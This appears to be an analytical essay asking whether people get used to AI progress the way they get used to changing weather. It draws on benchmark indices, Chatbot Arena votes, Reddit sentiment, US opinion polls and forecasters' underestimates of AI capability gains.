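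Suppose that a gain of 20 points multiplies the odds of success on any task by ten. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 was 20 points and took about fourteen months.

| Kind of task | Success before | Success after a gain of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99.5% |
| Middling | 50% | 91% |
| Very hard | 0.5% | 5% |

A programmer with moderately difficult tasks would see the tool go from unreliable to useful. Someone who asks only for recipes and birthday messages would go from one failure in 20 to one in 200. If they use AI a few times a week, it could take them months to notice the improvement. Someone with a very hard task would still see it fail 19 times out of 20. The second and third people would notice little even with long memories, because little has changed for them.

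How much progress people see also depends on which model they use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant less than two weeks later, but they score 161.7 and 143.6 on Epoch AI's index, a gap of 18 points. The best models had already passed Instant's score by the end of March 2025, more than a year earlier. Someone who is always a year behind would still see 14 points of improvement a year, because their model improves at the same pace as the best ones. Only people who stay with the same model would see no improvement. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models on the day of its release and now ranks 71st of 242, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. Someone still using it would have seen none of the 23 points the best score has gained since then, and after enough time might reasonably say that AI had stopped improving.

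This is the clearest way steady progress could be hidden from much of the public. It depends on what people are exposed to rather than what they remember. It has no real counterpart in weather, because everyone in a town experiences the same conditions.

### Harms that nobody mentions

Moore and colleagues found that people still minded extreme temperatures after they stopped mentioning them. The researchers could tell only because they also measured the mood of posts about other subjects. If the same thing happens with AI, a drop in complaints about some harm would not show that the harm had gone away.

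The Arena votes suggest that people won't get used to every kind of harm. Visitors complained more about the same faults over time because better models had raised their standards, so people are unlikely to get used to bad answers while the models keep improving. They could get used to harms that build up slowly as they use AI more, such as trusting it without checking or losing skills they no longer practice.

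There are some early signs of this in medicine. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer patients with AI. In routine cases, even skeptical staff thought it reasonable to trust the AI and move faster, and one of them spoke of "shortcuts creeping in". The usual performance measures captured the early gains but not the slow loss of expertise. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists that found the same pattern, and argues that user satisfaction is not enough to judge whether an AI system is good for its users in the long run.

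These are observations of small groups, and some of the most thoughtful staff did express unease. The analogy with weather is also imperfect. People feel a cold week, so it affects the mood of what they write even if they don't mention it. A doctor who is slowly losing a skill may feel fine, and may even enjoy the work more, until the AI makes a mistake that the doctor would once have caught. Scoring the mood of doctors' posts would miss this. A hospital could detect the loss by having staff plan a few cases each year without AI and comparing those plans with ones made before AI arrived.

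## What do reactions to AI so far show?

In June 2025, two and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that after some initial shock, "most of us are pretty used to it". He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", and described people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and very soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel.

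If so, people got used to AI much faster than Americans get used to strange weather. With the invented weights used earlier, a person in 2025 would take 30% of their sense of normal from 2023 and 70% from 2022 and before. Almost all of that earlier period came before ChatGPT, so AI should still have astonished them.

Altman gave no data, though, and runs a company that benefits if the public finds rapid progress easy to live with. The essay also mixes two reactions. People who ask when the novel is coming have stopped being impressed by the paragraph, but they are clearly following the progress.

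*The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, disputed that people were used to AI. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had still not found time to work out everything that OpenAI's o3 model could do. He argued that busy people are "finding ways to mostly ignore it". They pick up a few easy uses, take those for granted and don't notice what else the models can do. A demonstration of a model's abilities could help distinguish the two explanations, because it would surprise people who had ignored the model but not impress people who had adjusted to it. Neither writer tested this.

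AI researchers complained about something similar long before chatbots. *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of the field, describes critics who responded to each success, such as a program that played good checkers, by objecting that it wasn't really thinking. Many people drew the same conclusion about chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But this complaint is about what counts as intelligence. Everyone who followed the match noticed that the machine had won, and it was reasonable to conclude that chess needs less general intelligence than people had assumed.

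### The nearest thing to a measurement

No published study seems to have estimated an adaptation window for AI, meaning how many months or years of past AI make up people's sense of normal. The Chatbot Arena votes come closest, and they help explain why the window is hard to estimate.

Visitors to the site judged the same unchanged models more harshly as other models improved. But when progress is steady, people's standards rise at the same speed whether they lag by three months or three years, so that speed doesn't reveal the lag. A lag of many years is unlikely only because there were hardly any chatbots to remember from that long ago. To estimate the lag more precisely, researchers would need progress that changed pace or reached some people before others. Moore and colleagues could compare counties because some had warmed much more than others. But AI companies release a new model to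 much of the world at about the same time, and the average quality of the models on Arena rose in almost a straight line.

One good answer doesn't seem to reset people's expectations. Chen and colleagues used the votes to check whether visitors became harsher right after seeing a strong model. When the better model in a visitor's previous comparison was 100 rating points stronger, enough to win about 64% of the time, the chance that the visitor would next reject both answers changed by only 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

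For the same pair of models, a visitor's first recorded vote was also 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023. The increase across all votes was 17.8 points, so about two-thirds of it was present among apparent first-time voters. The site identifies visitors by network address, so some of them had probably voted before from a different connection.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. People judge a thing against a reference point formed from their past experience of similar things, so the reference point rises as those things improve. The learning rule for weather is a version of this idea that gives each past year a weight.

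In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it, whichever version they had. The Arena votes moved the other way. The two findings are compatible if people get better at using a particular system with practice but judge it more harshly when they see better ones. Arena visitors kept meeting better models, while participants in the experiment rated one chatbot as they got to know it.

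The other experiment did find that reactions faded. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,996 people talked to AI models over a month and rated each conversation. In the first conversation, people rated models that tried to build a relationship with them 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than models that avoided it. That advantage shrank as people had more conversations, which the researchers call hedonic habituation. So some of AI's appeal can wear off within weeks. But the experiment was about models' warmth, which did not increase from week to week the way capability does.

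### Reactions to new models on Reddit

If people were growing numb to AI, their comments on new models might become more neutral. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) tracked how tone changed across 668,063 posts from 20 AI forums on Reddit between October 2022 and December 2025. It used a language model to identify which AI system each post mentioned and whether the post was positive, neutral or negative about it.

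The neutral share of posts about OpenAI fell from about 45% to 33%, and the negative share rose from 27% to 46%. Posts about Google shifted in a similar way, but less. Posts about Anthropic became more positive. Between late 2023 and late 2025, their positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35% and their negative share fell from 49% to 27%. All three companies' models improved greatly over this period, so improvement alone can't explain why opinions of the companies moved in opposite directions.

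Reactions to single releases are just as poor a guide to capability. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared the posts before and after each release. The worst reaction was to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The share of positive posts fell by 8 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 16, with users praising its engineering but complaining about censorship, access and reliability. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the stronger GPT-5, many users protested, and some felt they had lost a friend. Those users were still comparing the new model with the old one, but more on its manner than on its abilities.

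One part of the Reddit data does resemble the Arena result. In the roughly 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, negative posts became steadily more common and positive posts less common. People's standards may have risen, or they may have had more to complain about, because OpenAI could change the product and its usage limits without changing the name.

These figures measure tone, so they correspond to the mood half of the weather study. The other half measured how often people commented at all. People who no longer find new models interesting don't post about them, so the share of posts that are negative can't show how many people have stopped posting.

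### Opinion polls

Polls also reach people who never post online. The longest comparable series is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. It tracks whether Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 65 and over |
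|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 59% |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that Americans concerned about AI outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. The ratio rose mainly because excitement halved, while concern grew by two-fifths. Pew introduced the question slightly differently in 2021, with a short definition of AI programs, so comparisons with that year are less exact.

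Concern about AI is well above its 2021 level in the country as a whole. If people were simply growing numb to AI, so that they stopped noticing it and stopped minding it, concern should have fallen as AI became familiar, and fallen most among those who use it most. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, yet the share of them who are more concerned than excited has nearly doubled since 2022. Only the 50 to 64 age group fits the numbing explanation even a little, with that share falling from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

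Most of the drop in excitement came between 2021 and 2023, when chatbots had only just arrived, and the figure has barely changed since. This timing doesn't seem to fit the idea that excitement wears off with exposure.

Lasting concern about AI doesn't contradict the weather findings, though, because unusual temperatures kept lowering Americans' mood after people stopped commenting on them. People could likewise stop remarking on each new model and still worry about AI. Answers to Pew's question could therefore be evidence only against the simpler claim that people get used to AI in every way.

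### Do worried people notice progress?

These polls don't show that the public is keeping track of what AI can do. Nearly all of the rise in Pew's figure came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after ChatGPT appeared. From September 2023 to September 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by more than 30 points, while national concern stayed between 50% and 52%.

A moving baseline could produce that pattern, since the gap people perceive between current AI and their baseline levels off when progress is steady. But the match is rough, because AI progress sped up in 2024, which should have widened the gap. One simpler explanation is that ChatGPT may have led many Americans to form their first opinion of AI, which they then kept.

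Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026, according to an annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. AI models improved in each of those years, so if people were judging AI by its abilities, they would have had to change their minds about whether better abilities were good or bad.

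Many respondents seem to be thinking about something else, especially work. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. People can form that view by using the latest models, but also from a news story or a hiring freeze. Politics matters too. Although Democrats and Republicans have access to the same models, 56% of Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 49% of Republicans.

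*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll from late September 2026, in which the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the country. The poll found that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% thought it was too slow, and about a quarter thought it was about right. The share who thought it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

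This may in a sense be direct evidence that people notice the progress. But people with a short memory could give the same answer, because the gap they perceive reflects how fast AI is improving. They would misjudge how far AI has come in total, which AP-NORC didn't ask about. It was also a single poll with no earlier one to compare it to, so we can't tell whether more people feel this way than before.

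Roser compared five surveys of randomly sampled Americans, and in all of them more people were negative about AI than positive. The percentages depended on the wording of the questions. When a survey offered a middle answer, many people chose it, which left fewer to choose a positive one. People who felt strongly were mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

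Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is weak evidence that people have not gone numb, because the question was about future systems. Someone could worry about those after reading a single article, without having noticed any difference between this year's models and last year's. Similarly, many more Americans believe in climate change than report having felt it.

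### Forecasters expected too little

Forecasts give a better test of whether people follow the progress, because a forecaster has to name a number that can later be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

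| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
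| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two predictions in the table were well above the average for the panel that collected them, so most other panelists missed by more. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now.

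Whether a short memory could explain these errors depends on how short it is. The best score on the Epoch index rose by only about 4 points in the year to September 2024, and then by about 14 points a year. Suppose three forecasters in March 2025 each predict the gain over the 21 months to the end of 2026. The first looks only at the last six months and expects about 25 points. The second looks at the years before that, as someone with the weather window would, and expects about 7. The third averages the old pace and the new one and expects about 16.

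The trend continued at 14 points a year, so forecasters who remembered only the most recent progress would have done best. A baseline of a few months doesn't explain why forecasts were too low. A baseline of several years would, but so would a memory of the whole history of AI, which includes even more slow years.

By Todd's own account, Todd knew in early 2025 that progress had sped up but was unsure whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the old one, so many of the forecasts landed about halfway between the two. Memory plays no part in this explanation. Expecting an unusual run to fade is often sensible, as in geopolitics, where dramatic changes are rare. Relying on that expectation here may be why superforecasters did so badly.

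Todd's second mistake was arithmetical. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles every six months, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Even someone who remembers every earlier score perfectly could see the first step, expect two more points each time, and predict 10% at the end instead of 32%.

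The baseline explanation fits the mathematics forecast even less well. When the researchers answered in December 2024, AI had never solved a problem of that kind, so they would have remembered no successes however far back they looked. Todd, who gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, had thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights might be larger.

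Todd's scoring covers one period, which began soon after a speed-up. The forecasts in the table are also less independent than they look, because the unexpected continuation of the faster pace would by itself make most of them too low. If progress had slowed in 2025, the cautious forecasters might have been more accurate than the company leaders. The company leaders may also have done well partly because they see their own models before anyone else.

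Forecasters who keep being surprised have at least noticed that AI is improving. Someone who had fully normalized the progress would expect each year's gain. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.
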